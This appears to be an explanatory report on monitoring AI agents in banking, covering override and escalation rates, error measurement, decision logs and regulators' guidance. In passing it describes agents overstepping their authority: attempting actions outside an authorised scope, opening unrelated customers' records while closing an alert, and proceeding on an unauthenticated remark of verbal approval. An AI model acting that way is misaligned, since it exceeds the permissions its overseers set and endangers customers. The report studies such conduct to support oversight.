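# Monitoring AI agents in bank operations: override rates, escalation accuracy and error rates

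## What AI agents do in bank operations and why their decisions are monitored

An AI agent in a bank is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks and can act on the bank's own systems as well as give advice. Banks use agents to sort fraud and money-laundering alerts, check new customers, reconcile accounts, handle disputes, and prepare or make payments. These jobs involve many small decisions, most of them easy, and a bank saves money by letting the agent make the easy ones without a person. This also creates risk, because an agent that handles ten thousand cases a week can repeat one mistake hundreds of times before anyone reviews a case.

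A bank can check whether an agent acts alone when it should not by measuring how often people overrule it, how often it hands cases to a person, how often it is right to do so, and how often its decisions are wrong.

### One fraud alert, step by step

techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026), a report from a British trade body for technology firms, describes agentic fraud detection as already running in live contact centres. The case that follows is an illustration with invented amounts and limits, not a record from a real bank.

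Late at night, a customer uses her bank's app to send £4,800 to an account she has never paid before. A conventional scoring model rates the payment as unusual, the payments system holds it, and an alert enters the AI agent's queue. The agent reads the alert, including the score and the rule that triggered it, then the payment details, a year of the customer's transactions and the notes on her file. It then calls tools, which are functions in other systems that the bank lets it use. One looks up the phone used to request the payment and shows that it was registered two days ago. Another confirms that the payee's name matches the name on the receiving account. A third messages the customer to ask whether she made the payment, and she answers yes within a minute.

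On this evidence the agent proposes to release the payment, stating 90% confidence that it is genuine. Suppose the bank has already decided that the agent may, on its own, release held payments of up to £500, extend a hold for a few hours and send customers preset messages. It must ask a person before it releases a larger payment, blocks an account or closes the case of a customer flagged as vulnerable. The £4,800 payment is over the limit, so the case goes to an analyst. She rings the customer, who says a man claiming to work in the bank's fraud team told her to move her savings to a "safe account" and to say yes to any message. The analyst refuses the payment.

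A good log lets someone unfamiliar with this case reconstruct it months later. It records what the agent read, each tool call and its result, the versions of the model and its instructions, the proposed action and the agent's confidence in it, the permission rule that applied, and what the analyst decided, when, and why.

### The basic terms

Handing the case to the analyst before any money moved was an *escalation*. The bank's limit required this one, but an agent can also choose to escalate, for instance when the evidence conflicts. The analyst is the *reviewer*, and her refusal was an *override*, which is a reviewer's change to what the agent proposed or did. The agent's proposal to release the payment was an *error* because the payment was a fraud.

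If the payment were £480 and everything else stayed the same, the agent would release it without asking, which would make this an *autonomous decision*. An analyst checking a sample of closed alerts the next morning might notice the new phone and the new payee. She could then reverse the decision and try to recall the money, though the fraudster would probably have moved it by then. If nobody checked, the customer would lose the £480 and the count of overrides would stay at zero. Much of the difficulty in monitoring agents arises because an override is recorded only when someone reviews a decision and disagrees with it, so the count misses errors in decisions nobody reviewed.

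*Calibration* is the agreement between an agent's confidence and how often it is right. Of the payments that a calibrated agent rates as 90% likely to be genuine, nine in ten are genuine. This matters because confidence helps to settle which cases an agent should take alone. Suppose an analyst's review costs the bank £8. For a £480 payment with a 1% chance of fraud, the expected loss from releasing it is £4.80, so a review costs more than it saves. At a 10% chance the expected loss is £48 and the review is well worth having. (The sum leaves out distress to the customer and the chance that the analyst gets it wrong too.)

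An agent is *too aggressive* when it acts alone on cases where the expected loss from error exceeds the cost of review. By this definition, the agent in the example was too aggressive when it released £480 at 90% confidence. The bank was at fault because it had set a limit on the amount and ignored the confidence. Poor calibration is a separate fault, and it can cause errors even when the limit takes confidence into account. If the agent reports 99% confidence on payments of which only 90% are genuine, such a limit will still let them through.

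### What a wrong decision costs, and when to review

Fraud alerts are one kind of work among several, and the price of a mistake differs from one to the next.

- In customer checks, where a bank confirms who an applicant is and searches sanctions lists for the name, a wrong pass gives a criminal an account and may bring the bank a fine, while a wrong refusal shuts an honest person out.
- An agent that closes a sound money-laundering alert leaves a crime unreported; one that keeps false alerts open uses up investigators' time.
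- In reconciliation, the matching of one set of records against another, a false match hides a missing or duplicated payment, and the cost can grow until somebody finds it.
- In a dispute, refusing a valid claim leaves the customer out of pocket and invites a complaint, and paying a false claim costs the bank the money.
- A payment with the wrong amount or the wrong payee sends out money that the bank may never recover.

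Jessica Rusu of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that financial crime costs the UK roughly £15 billion a year, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Because that total covers all financial crime, it gives a sense of the stakes but can't be used to estimate the cost of a single wrong release.

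These costs affect when a person should review a case. Review before the agent acts can prevent a loss, but the customer has to wait and the bank pays for a person's time on every case, including the many that were fine. Review afterward lets the agent work at full speed and the bank check only a sample, but some errors will already have caused damage. An accountant can undo a false match days later if nobody has relied on it, whereas money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission believes controls should fit an application's permissions and potential impact, without requiring a person to approve every output or action.

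### Four outcomes for a proposed action

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a design that places a checkpoint between an AI agent's decision and its execution. MAS developed the design, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), with financial institutions and technology firms. "Runtime" means the time when the agent is at work, as opposed to being tested. Fintech News Singapore reported that the design is meant for agents that can, for example, initiate payments, submit trading orders, approve credit applications or file regulatory reports.

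Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* lists four components that work on a single structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The first, agent identity, links the proposed action to an entry in a register of known agents. The second, a controls repository, holds the institution's own rules, drawn from its policies, regulation, product terms and customers' mandates. The third, the disposition engine, compares the action with those rules and assigns an outcome. The fourth, an audit log, accepts new entries and prevents silent changes to old ones.

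The engine can assign four outcomes. The examples here continue the invented fraud case.

- *Auto-execute*: the action goes ahead with no person involved, as with a £480 release to a payee the customer has paid for years.
- *Observe*: the action goes ahead, but with a flag for monitoring. A bank might choose this for a £480 release to a new payee.
- *Escalate*: the action waits for a person, as the £4,800 release did.
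- *Deny*: the action does not go ahead. A bank would want this if the agent tried to pay an account on a sanctions list.

Auto-execute and observe both produce autonomous decisions, because no person approves the action first. A denial is neither an escalation nor an override, because a rule stopped the agent and no reviewer took part. A bank that counted denials as overrides would overstate how often its staff disagree with the agent.

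According to Fintech News Singapore, institutions can build the checkpoint by having the agent itself produce the record before each action, or by using a gateway to intercept the calls that an existing agent makes to other systems. The gateway has an advantage for monitoring because it does not rely on the agent to report its own actions.

SAFR is a reference model that a bank may adapt or ignore. It is not regulatory guidance, and Baker McKenzie (2026), an international law firm, stresses that SAFR does not set supervisory expectations or anticipate future guidance.

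### How far banks have gone

The fullest British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, which contained the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown by degree of autonomy; the numbers of firms in the last column are calculated from its percentages.

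| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Firms, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy and limited human involvement | 2% | 2 |

One firm can appear in several rows. The shares are of firms, not agents, so the first row does not mean that 80% of agents only support human decisions. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) describes most deployed agents as recommending actions while people decide and execute, but the table cannot show what percentage of agents work this way.

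The survey's use of "agent" is also looser than the definition at the start of this section, which requires the power to act. Under that definition, the lower three rows matter more than the headline figure of 80%. DIGIT reported that productivity and coding agents were the most common types, and no more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. An agent with authority to release payments, like the one in the fraud case, would therefore be rare among these firms.

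The respondents included insurers and investment firms as well as banks, and participation was voluntary, as Whittaker (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services the AI survey* when the survey opened. Legal 500 cautions that the results describe the participating firms and not the whole sector.

Surveys elsewhere give lower figures. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (April 2026) put the share of financial firms experimenting with agentic AI at 52% worldwide. HK01 reported that the Hong Kong regulator found 30% of its respondents using it and 25% running pilots. In IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 41% of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries said their banks used it, though two of the three organisations behind that research, SAS and Microsoft, sell AI products to banks. Much of the variation probably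 comes from differences in who answered and what they took "agentic" to mean.

### Why a test before launch is not enough

A bank should test an agent on past cases before launch. The results apply only to those cases and the version tested, and both the agent and the cases it handles will change.

An agent's error rate can change after testing because the cases change. Suppose that in testing one alert in ten is hard, and that the agent is wrong on 11% of hard alerts and 1% of easy ones. Its overall error rate is 2%. If fraudsters then find a new method and hard alerts grow to three in ten, the rate doubles to 4% even though the agent is unchanged. Prompts, the standing instructions that the bank writes for the agent, also change, and an edit that fixes one fault can alter behaviour on cases the editor did not consider. Tools change too, as when a data supplier renames a field, or when a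 failed lookup returns an empty result and the agent treats it as a clean record.

AI agents often run on models supplied by another company. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in the British survey and 53% of those that firms classed as highly material. A supplier can update or withdraw a model when it chooses, and a bank may have little means of seeing what changed. For highly material third-party systems, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements, according to Legal 500. The three largest providers accounted for 54% of reported relationships for access to models, according to Lewis Silkin, so one supplier's update could alter agents at many firms at once.

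The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers discussions with firms in late 2025. Several participants argued that traditional validation, which relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable in its current form as agentic systems spread. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole systems. Firms have an interest in lighter validation, which is a reason for some caution about their criticism of the traditional method, but the case for monitoring outcomes does not depend on that criticism. The FCA also considers ongoing monitoring and clear escalation routes good practice, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. However, DIGIT reports that only about half of the full respondents to the October survey said they had ongoing monitoring.

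## What banks measure and what supervisors ask for

Banks were counting overrides in consumer lending long before they had AI agents, so the measure comes with a history.

### Overrides in credit scoring

A credit score predicts how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. Lenders approve most applicants who score above a chosen cutoff and decline most who score below it, but let staff override the result in some cases. In a *high-side override*, staff decline an applicant whose score passes, and in a *low-side override*, they approve one whose score fails. The Comptroller's Handbook, which examiners at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency use, covers both kinds. Lenders commonly track how many of each their staff make, the reasons for them, and how the resulting loans perform.

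An example shows why lenders count high-side and low-side overrides separately. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 700 pass the bank's score while 300 fail. Staff decline 35 of the 700, a high-side rate of 5%, and approve 15 of the 300, a low-side rate of 5%. The overall rate is also 5%. The next month, the same numbers pass and fail, but staff decline nobody who passed and approve 50 who failed. The overall rate is still 5%, but the low-side rate has risen to almost 17%.

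The bank can also learn more from low-side overrides than from high-side ones. It can see whether people approved on the low side repay their loans. If they default no more often than borrowers who barely passed, the staff probably know something that the score leaves out. People declined on the high side never get the loan, so the bank can't see whether they would have repaid it.

The same split works for an agent that handles fraud alerts. When a reviewer stops a payment that the agent would have released, that is something like a high-side override, and it may prevent a theft. Releasing a payment that the agent would have blocked is more like a low-side override, and may spare an honest customer a delay. A bank that adds the two together loses most of the information.

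The comparison with credit scoring has limits. A credit score is a single number compared with a fixed cutoff, whereas an agent takes several steps, and a reviewer may object to an early step, such as a search of the wrong customer's records, as well as to the final action. Some lenders send a middle band of scores to an underwriter, but the lender sets that band, while an agent may choose which cases to escalate. Lenders using credit scores therefore have a good deal of experience with overrides but much less with judging whether a system escalates the right cases.

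### Singapore: the override rate as a check on reviewers

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) defines the human override rate as how often people reject or modify an agent's actions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and does not supervise banks, wrote the framework for organisations in any industry. IMDA added the measure, along with reviewers' response times, in version 1.5, published in May 2026 after comments from more than 60 companies.

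IMDA recommends using override rates and response times to audit human oversight. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve whatever the agent proposes. A short response time may point to fatigue or to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. IMDA also suggests looking for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

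This advice is useful but imprecise. IMDA does not specify a denominator, so one bank could divide overrides by the decisions its staff reviewed and another by everything the agent did, and both could claim to follow the framework. IMDA also does not say how low an override rate must be to cause concern. A good agent working on easy cases will also have a low rate, so a low rate can justify a closer look at the reviewers but does not prove that they have stopped checking.

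On escalation, IMDA suggests checkpoints where a person must approve high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour. Users may also set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, perhaps with a confidence score, and reviewers can be required to write down their reasons for high-risk actions.

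IMDA wants automated monitoring alongside the reviewers, with alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or repeated failures to call a tool. If no reviewer can be reached, the system should deny the action by default. These controls determine which cases reach a person, but they don't measure how many of those cases needed review or how many cases that needed review never reached anyone.

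Automated monitoring attracts interest partly because people cannot watch everything. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. Some financial officials have similar doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought it more important to retain overall accountability. If banks move away from approving each action, they will have fewer reviewed decisions from which to calculate an override rate.

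### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final texts

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters. It issued a consultation draft on 10 June 2026 and a final report on 15 October.

The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) advises institutions to track when people override AI recommendations, look for patterns, and use what they find to improve both the system and the oversight. For agents, it suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve recommendations unchanged, and overrides that "suggest pervasive misalignment", meaning that the agent's decisions regularly depart from what the institution wants. A bank that followed the draft would therefore investigate unusually low or high override rates, though the FSB gives no figure for what counts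 as low or high.

The draft also proposes that the staff who monitor a system after launch should not be those who designed it, and that institutions should reward reviewers for the quality of their oversight decisions. Both proposals affect how reliable the numbers are. A bank that rewards speed alone gives reviewers a reason to agree with the agent, because agreeing is usually quicker than investigating.

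The FSB went into more detail on errors. It listed several dimensions of performance, including accuracy, robustness in new conditions, and stability (whether the same task gives the same result at different times). It advised institutions to set thresholds for which results are acceptable, which warrant investigation, and which indicate a serious problem, preferably before seeing the results.

The FSB acknowledged that this is harder with agents. A bank must judge both whether the agent achieved its objective and whether its steps were appropriate. Suppose an agent correctly closes a false fraud alert but opens the records of forty unrelated customers along the way. A simple error rate would count this as a success. The draft recommends monitoring tool access for this kind of overreach and recording the agent's intermediate steps.

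The draft describes escalation arrangements in which people step in only periodically or when needed, for instance when the system has low confidence in its output. An agent might also hand over to a person automatically when its accuracy falls outside a set limit or when a user asks. For agents that carry out financial transactions, the FSB suggested requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value and restricting their direct access to payment systems.

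The final report gives such rules more weight. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reported that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. According to Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, the intensity of oversight should also depend on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. Press coverage of the final report focuses on the approval triggers, so the wording about overrides is best attributed to the June draft.

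An agent's escalation rate depends on the bank's rules as well as the agent's own judgement. If a bank lowers the threshold for human approval from £500 to £250, more cases will go to people even though the agent is no more cautious than before. A bank therefore needs to record whether a rule required each escalation or the agent chose it.

The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that institutions adapt their human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that new tools or prompts can change an agent's actions and capabilities. A bank that pools overrides from before and after such a change may in effect be averaging the results of two different agents.

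### British and American supervisors

The FCA's examples of good and poor practice, published on 19 October 2026, are general about measurement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) lists monitoring and clearly defined triggers for human oversight and escalation among the features the FCA associates with safe deployment. The National Law Review summary does not mention a specific rate.

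Escalation can mean staff raising a concern with someone who has the authority to deal with it, or an agent handing a case, such as a suspicious payment, to an analyst. Some firms had deployed AI before they established governance, and when risks emerged they had no clear route for escalating issues or challenging decisions. That finding is about staff raising concerns. A bank could have excellent committees for handling those concerns and still not know how well its agents escalate cases.

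The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) also reports that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, a fault that bears more directly on the rates. It adds that, in the FCA's view, firms' incident reporting must cover significant AI failures and near-misses. Some overrides are near-misses. If an agent proposes releasing a large transfer to a fraudster and an analyst stops it, the customer loses nothing, and the bank might record the case only as one more override in a monthly total. To follow the FCA's view, the bank would need to identify such cases individually, because an override rate counts a £5 correction the same as a prevented loss of £50,000.

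The examples create no new requirements. Firms remain bound by existing law, including the Consumer Duty, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) stresses that firms can't pass this responsibility to an algorithm or a vendor, and predicts that the examples will indicate where supervisors will look. A bank may choose its own measures, but it should be able to show evidence that its AI tools give customers good outcomes. An override rate might form part of that evidence, but only for the cases that somebody reviewed.

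The FCA may ask for more in time. In July 2026 the Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned to examine AI in retail finance, called for a shift from validating models at deployment toward monitoring them in live use. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the review calls for firms to monitor model drift, degradation and outliers, among other things. Drift is a gradual change in a model's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results less reliable. The Paypers reports that the FCA is acting on six of the review's seven priority recommendations.

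The US banking agencies' model-risk guidance of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI. Within a single workflow, it could therefore cover the conventional statistical model that scores a payment as suspicious but not the agent that reads the alert and proposes to release the payment. The bank's ordinary legal duties on payments and financial crime still apply to the result.

The table sets out the status of each text and what it offers a bank that wants to choose measures.

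| Text | Status | Measures or triggers for agents |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA framework, May 2026 | Advice to organisations in any industry | Names override rate and response time; no thresholds |
| FSB draft, June 2026 | Consultation on voluntary practices for financial institutions | Tracking of overrides; several dimensions of performance, with thresholds set by the institution |
| FSB final report, October 2026 | Voluntary practices for financial institutions | Risk-based triggers for human approval |
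| FCA examples, October 2026 | Illustrations; existing rules bind firms | Ongoing monitoring and defined escalation triggers |
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Supervisory guidance | None; agentic AI is out of scope |

The FSB's June draft sets no binding rate, but the law firm Skadden's guide to it, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), predicts that it will influence supervisory practice. The guide notes that the draft brings together expectations already emerging among major regulators. A bank that ignores overrides now may later have to explain that choice to an examiner.

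Supervisors also have good reason not to set a single threshold for every bank and agent. An agent that matches routine invoices should not have the same override rate as one that investigates suspected money laundering, and a bank that sends only its hardest cases to reviewers will have a higher rate than one that sends a random sample. The lack of common definitions is harder to justify. Supervisors could let banks set their own thresholds and still ask them to state the denominator used for each rate.

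### What banks say they do

The FSB drew its case studies from real financial institutions, which it did not name. In one, a large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and found in testing that it did not consistently outperform the existing model. The training data also did not represent the data the new model would encounter in use. The bank postponed the deployment. The case is a good example of testing before launch, but it concerns a trading model and does not cover how people and an agent divide decisions.

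Another case study describes how several international banks manage AI bought from suppliers. They ask suppliers for standard disclosures, read release notes to catch new AI features that they have not approved, schedule periodic reassessments, and write notification clauses into contracts. These practices help a bank learn of a supplier's update, which it would notice late, if at all, from override rates. Knowing the date of an update also lets the bank compare its figures from before and after it.

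One case study in IMDA's framework comes fairly close to bank payments. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the agent to see certain employee records and sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer. The system checks every action against this authorisation, blocks any action outside it before it is carried out, and logs the attempt. The case study gives no count of these attempts, but the log would let the company track how often the agent tries to exceed its authority. This is a useful warning sign that an override rate would miss, because no reviewer is involved.

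When companies publish results, they tend to report time saved. A large financial institution in Hong Kong uses an agent built by Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, to answer security and compliance questionnaires. According to the case study in IMDA's framework, the work typically took more than 100 hours and now takes 15 minutes. These figures warrant some caution because Cyber Sierra sells the product, and they don't measure how many answers were wrong.

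### How many firms monitor their agents

The survey by the Bank of England and the FCA is still the best evidence on monitoring. About half of the full respondents reported ongoing monitoring, while many more than half had deployed agents. At least around 30 firms were therefore using agents without reporting ongoing monitoring, and the number would be higher if some of the firms that reported monitoring had no agents.

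The two regulators had no product to sell, which makes their survey more trustworthy than most, but firms have some incentive to appear careful when they answer their own regulator. "Ongoing monitoring" is also a broad term. It could mean that a team rechecks a random sample of the agent's decisions every week, or that a dashboard shows whether the system is running. Readers cannot tell from the published share how many firms count overrides or test whether their agents escalate the right cases.

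The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. These figures imply that about 58% of all the firms surveyed had agents with some autonomy. That is well above the British survey's shares for conditional and broad autonomy, though much of the gap may be due to the surveys counting different things as autonomy. The Alliance's figures measure deployment, so they show how many firms might need to monitor their agents, but not how many do.

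### Published rates

No named bank appears to have published an override rate, an escalation rate or an error rate for an AI agent in its operations. Banks have understandable reasons for withholding these figures. Fraudsters would like to know which payments an agent releases without human approval, and a published error rate may prompt questions from customers and lawyers. Without shared definitions, a bank that counted its errors thoroughly could also look worse than one that barely looked for them. But without published figures, outsiders can't tell what a normal rate would be, and neither can a bank setting up its first agent.

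The nearest available figure comes from Salesforce, a business software company that sells AI agents. It has reported an escalation rate (the share of cases an agent passes to people) of 32%.

A bank can learn very little about its own agents from Salesforce's escalation rate. If 250 of the 1,000 cases needed a person, the 320 that the agent escalated might include 240 of them or only 100. The agent would have wrongly kept 10 cases in the first scenario and 150 in the second, with the same escalation rate. Salesforce's business also differs from a bank's in its mix of cases and the consequences of a mistake. Because Salesforce sells agents, it has an interest in how their performance looks, but it is unclear whether that would push the rate up or down, since a low rate suggests efficiency and a higher one suggests caution.

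So banks should not use 32% as a target or benchmark. It is more useful for a bank to compare its figures with its own earlier ones for the same kind of case, provided it counted both in the same way.

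## How to define and count overrides, escalations and errors

Each rate is one count of logged events divided by another, so a bank can calculate a rate only if its log records the events in both counts. If the log stores the final action but not the agent's original proposal, the bank cannot later tell whether a reviewer changed anything.

### What each decision should leave in the log

A bank needs these fields for every decision, including the ones no person saw at the time.

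| Field | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version | Model, instructions, tools and permissions in force | Separating results from before and after a change |
| Proposed action | What the agent meant to do, saved before anyone could alter it | Detecting an override |
| Confidence, if any | The agent's figure and the limit that applied | Calibration |
| Escalation and its cause | Whether the case went to a person first, and what sent it there | Escalation rate, precision and recall |
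| Reviewer's decision | Accepted, edited or replaced, with the final version | Override rate |
| Reason code | A choice from a short fixed list, such as "wrong customer record" | Sorting overrides by type |
| Time spent | How long the reviewer worked on the case | Cost of review, and a hint of hurried checking |
| Later outcome | Fraud report, complaint or investigation result, with its date | Finding errors that reviewers missed |

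The model name alone does not identify the agent version. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes also recording the surrounding software and its policy settings, available tools, credentials and roles, hosting environment, accountable owner, and the period when that configuration was in force. The same product poses a different risk with read-only access than with live credentials. A bank can store each configuration once and log only its identifier with each decision.

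The record of a reviewer's decision should come from the approval system, not from the agent's account of it. *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that drafts credit memos and takes a remark like "approval confirmed verbally" as permission to proceed. The paper's design accepts only an authenticated approval event.

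*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) gives example rules for a bank payments agent. For instance, the agent must escalate any payment with a risk score of 0.70 or more, and any payment of £1,000 or more to a new payee. The log records the identifier of the rule that applied, so an analyst can later see why a case went to a person. It keeps entries for 90 days, which may be too short for the last field in the table because some customers take longer to discover a fraud.

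### One month of 10,000 alerts

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 fraud alerts in a month. It escalates 800 and closes the other 9,200 alone. Reviewers judge that 480 of the 800 needed a person, and they change the agent's recommendation in 240. Analysts also recheck 500 of the closed alerts, chosen at random. They find 20 that should have gone to a person and reverse the agent's decision on all 20.

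| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Escalated cases ÷ all cases handled | 800 ÷ 10,000 = 8% |
| Override rate | Overrides ÷ decisions reviewed | 260 ÷ 1,300 = 20% |
| Escalation precision | Escalated cases that needed a person ÷ escalated cases | 480 ÷ 800 = 60% |
| Escalation recall | Escalated cases that needed a person ÷ all cases that needed one | 480 ÷ about 848 = about 57% |
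| Error rate of closed alerts | Wrong closures ÷ closures | About 4%, estimated from 20 ÷ 500 |

The 20% is only one of four figures that the bank could reasonably call its override rate:

- 30% of escalations (240 of 800)
- 4% of checked closures (20 of 500)
- 20% of everything reviewed (260 of 1,300)
- 2.6% of all alerts (260 of 10,000)

The 30% and the 4% each describe one group of cases. The 20% combines the two groups in proportions that depend on how many closures the bank chose to check. If it had checked 1,000 closures and found the same 4% to be wrong, it would have counted 280 overrides in 1,800 reviews, or about 16%, even though the agent was no better. The 2.6% has a different fault, because it includes the 8,700 unchecked closures as if a reviewer had agreed with them. With the larger check, it would rise slightly, to 2.8%, so the same extra checking makes the agent look better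 on one measure and worse on the other. Reporting the 30% and the 4% separately, with the counts beside them, is safer.

The denominator can also change when an agent goes live. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, distinguishes a trial mode, in which people review every result, from a production mode, in which they review only the results that the organisation's policy selects. If people had reviewed all 10,000 alerts, as in trial mode, they would have made roughly 608 overrides (the 240, plus 4% of 9,200), a rate of about 6%. A bank that compared this with the pooled 20% after launch would think the override rate had more than tripled.

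Timing causes a smaller version of the same problem. An analyst may reverse a September closure in October. If the bank divides October's reversals by the October closures it checked, the numerator and the denominator cover different decisions. Grouping everything by the date of the agent's decision avoids this, though September's figures will then keep changing as outcomes come in.

### Why recall needs checks of closed cases

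The bank can calculate escalation precision from the 800 escalated cases alone. Recall also depends on how many of the 9,200 cases the agent closed should have been escalated. Without the random check, the bank would know that precision was 60%, but recall could be anywhere from 5%, if every closed case needed a person, to 100%, if none did.

If 4% of the 9,200 closed alerts needed a person, as the check suggests, the agent missed about 368 cases. It escalated another 480 that needed a person, so its recall was about 57% (480 of 848). Because the check sampled only 500 alerts, the 95% interval for the 4% is wide, from about 2.6% to 6.1%. The agent may therefore have missed between about 240 cases (67% recall) and 561 cases (46% recall). The bank can say that the agent probably misses at least a third of the cases that need a person, but not whether it misses more than half.

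The agent escalated 800 alerts and about 848 needed a person, so its escalation rate was about right. But many of the alerts it escalated did not need a person.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Sharma tested a fraud-investigation agent on 60 difficult cases from a synthetic set of mobile-money transactions. The agent was wrong on 21 of them. The system escalated 2 cases, both of them errors, so its escalation precision was 100% and its recall about 10%. The agent was right on 39 of the remaining 58 cases, or 67%, compared with 65% of all 60. Sharma could calculate recall because the dataset labels every transaction as fraudulent or genuine, but a bank has no such labels for its live alerts.

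The figures from NatWest, a British bank, also come from tests with known answers, not live cases. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for handoffs by an agent that sorts customers' reports of fraud, scams and disputes. The handoffs covered situations such as a customer seeming vulnerable or wanting to end the chat, which are easier to define in advance than a doubtful fraud decision.

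### What counts as needing a person

Precision and recall both depend on who "needed a person", and there are at least two reasonable standards. One looks back and counts the cases where the agent's own answer was wrong, as in the figures from Sharma's test. The other asks whether review was worth its cost given what the agent could know at the time, which is the comparison behind the term "too aggressive". *Act or Escalate?* (2026) frames the choice in the same way. If reviewers are always right, escalation pays when

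(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of review,

where p is the chance that the agent is right. For the earlier £480 payment and £8 review, the break-even chance of error is about 1.7%. At that level most escalated payments will turn out to be fine, and escalating them was still correct.

Among the 10,000 alerts, reviewers judged that 480 escalations needed a person but changed only 240 recommendations, so they agreed with the agent in at least 240 of the 480. If the bank counted an escalation as needing a person only when the reviewer changed the recommendation, precision would fall from 60% to 30%, and recall from 57% to about 39%. Precision would then always equal the override rate on escalations.

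The standard may also account for how good the reviewers are. *READY or Not* (2026) set reliability targets for agents and measured how many cases had to go to people to meet them. Using the same agent results, an average of 76.3% of cases went to review when the researchers assumed that reviewers would handle 80% of their cases successfully, and 53.0% when they assumed 90%.

### Edits, direction and missing recommendations

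Suppose that in 60 of the 240 changed recommendations the reviewer only reworded the case note. Leaving these out lowers the override rate on escalations from 30% to 22.5%. The Singapore framework would include them, because it counts modifications as well as rejections. Both rates can be calculated from Shahid and colleagues' override record, which stores the original, the exact changes, the reviewer's reasons and a flag for whether the underlying decision stayed the same. In their view, many edits that preserve the decision suggest that the agent decides well but expresses its decisions badly, while frequent replacement of the decision itself points to poor judgement. A bank would have to settle the borderline cases itself. One workable rule is to count any change to the money, the customer's treatment or a legal report as a new decision.

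Overrides that make a decision stricter and those that make it more lenient also need separate denominators, as high-side and low-side overrides do in lending. Suppose all 240 changes altered the decision, and the agent had recommended closing 500 of the escalated alerts and blocking the payment in the other 300. Reviewers found 200 of the 500 recommendations to close too lenient (40%) and 40 of the 300 recommendations to block too strict (13%). A check of closed alerts will only find decisions that were too lenient, because closing is the most lenient action the agent can take. To find out how often the agent is too strict, a bank has to review the payments the agent blocked or proposed to block.

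Some escalations arrive with no recommendation. Szpruch and colleagues separate an *escalation*, where the system has a candidate answer but can't confirm it with enough confidence, from an *abstention*, where it reaches no verified answer within its permitted number of steps. Both go to a person, but a reviewer can't override an answer that doesn't exist, so abstentions should stay out of the override rate's denominator. If 100 of the 800 escalated alerts were abstentions, the 240 changes would come from 700 recommendations and the rate would be 34%. Szpruch and colleagues read a rise in abstentions as a sign of harder tasks or too few permitted steps, and a rise in escalations as a sign of weaker verification, perhaps because the model or the data has changed.

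### Escalations forced by a rule

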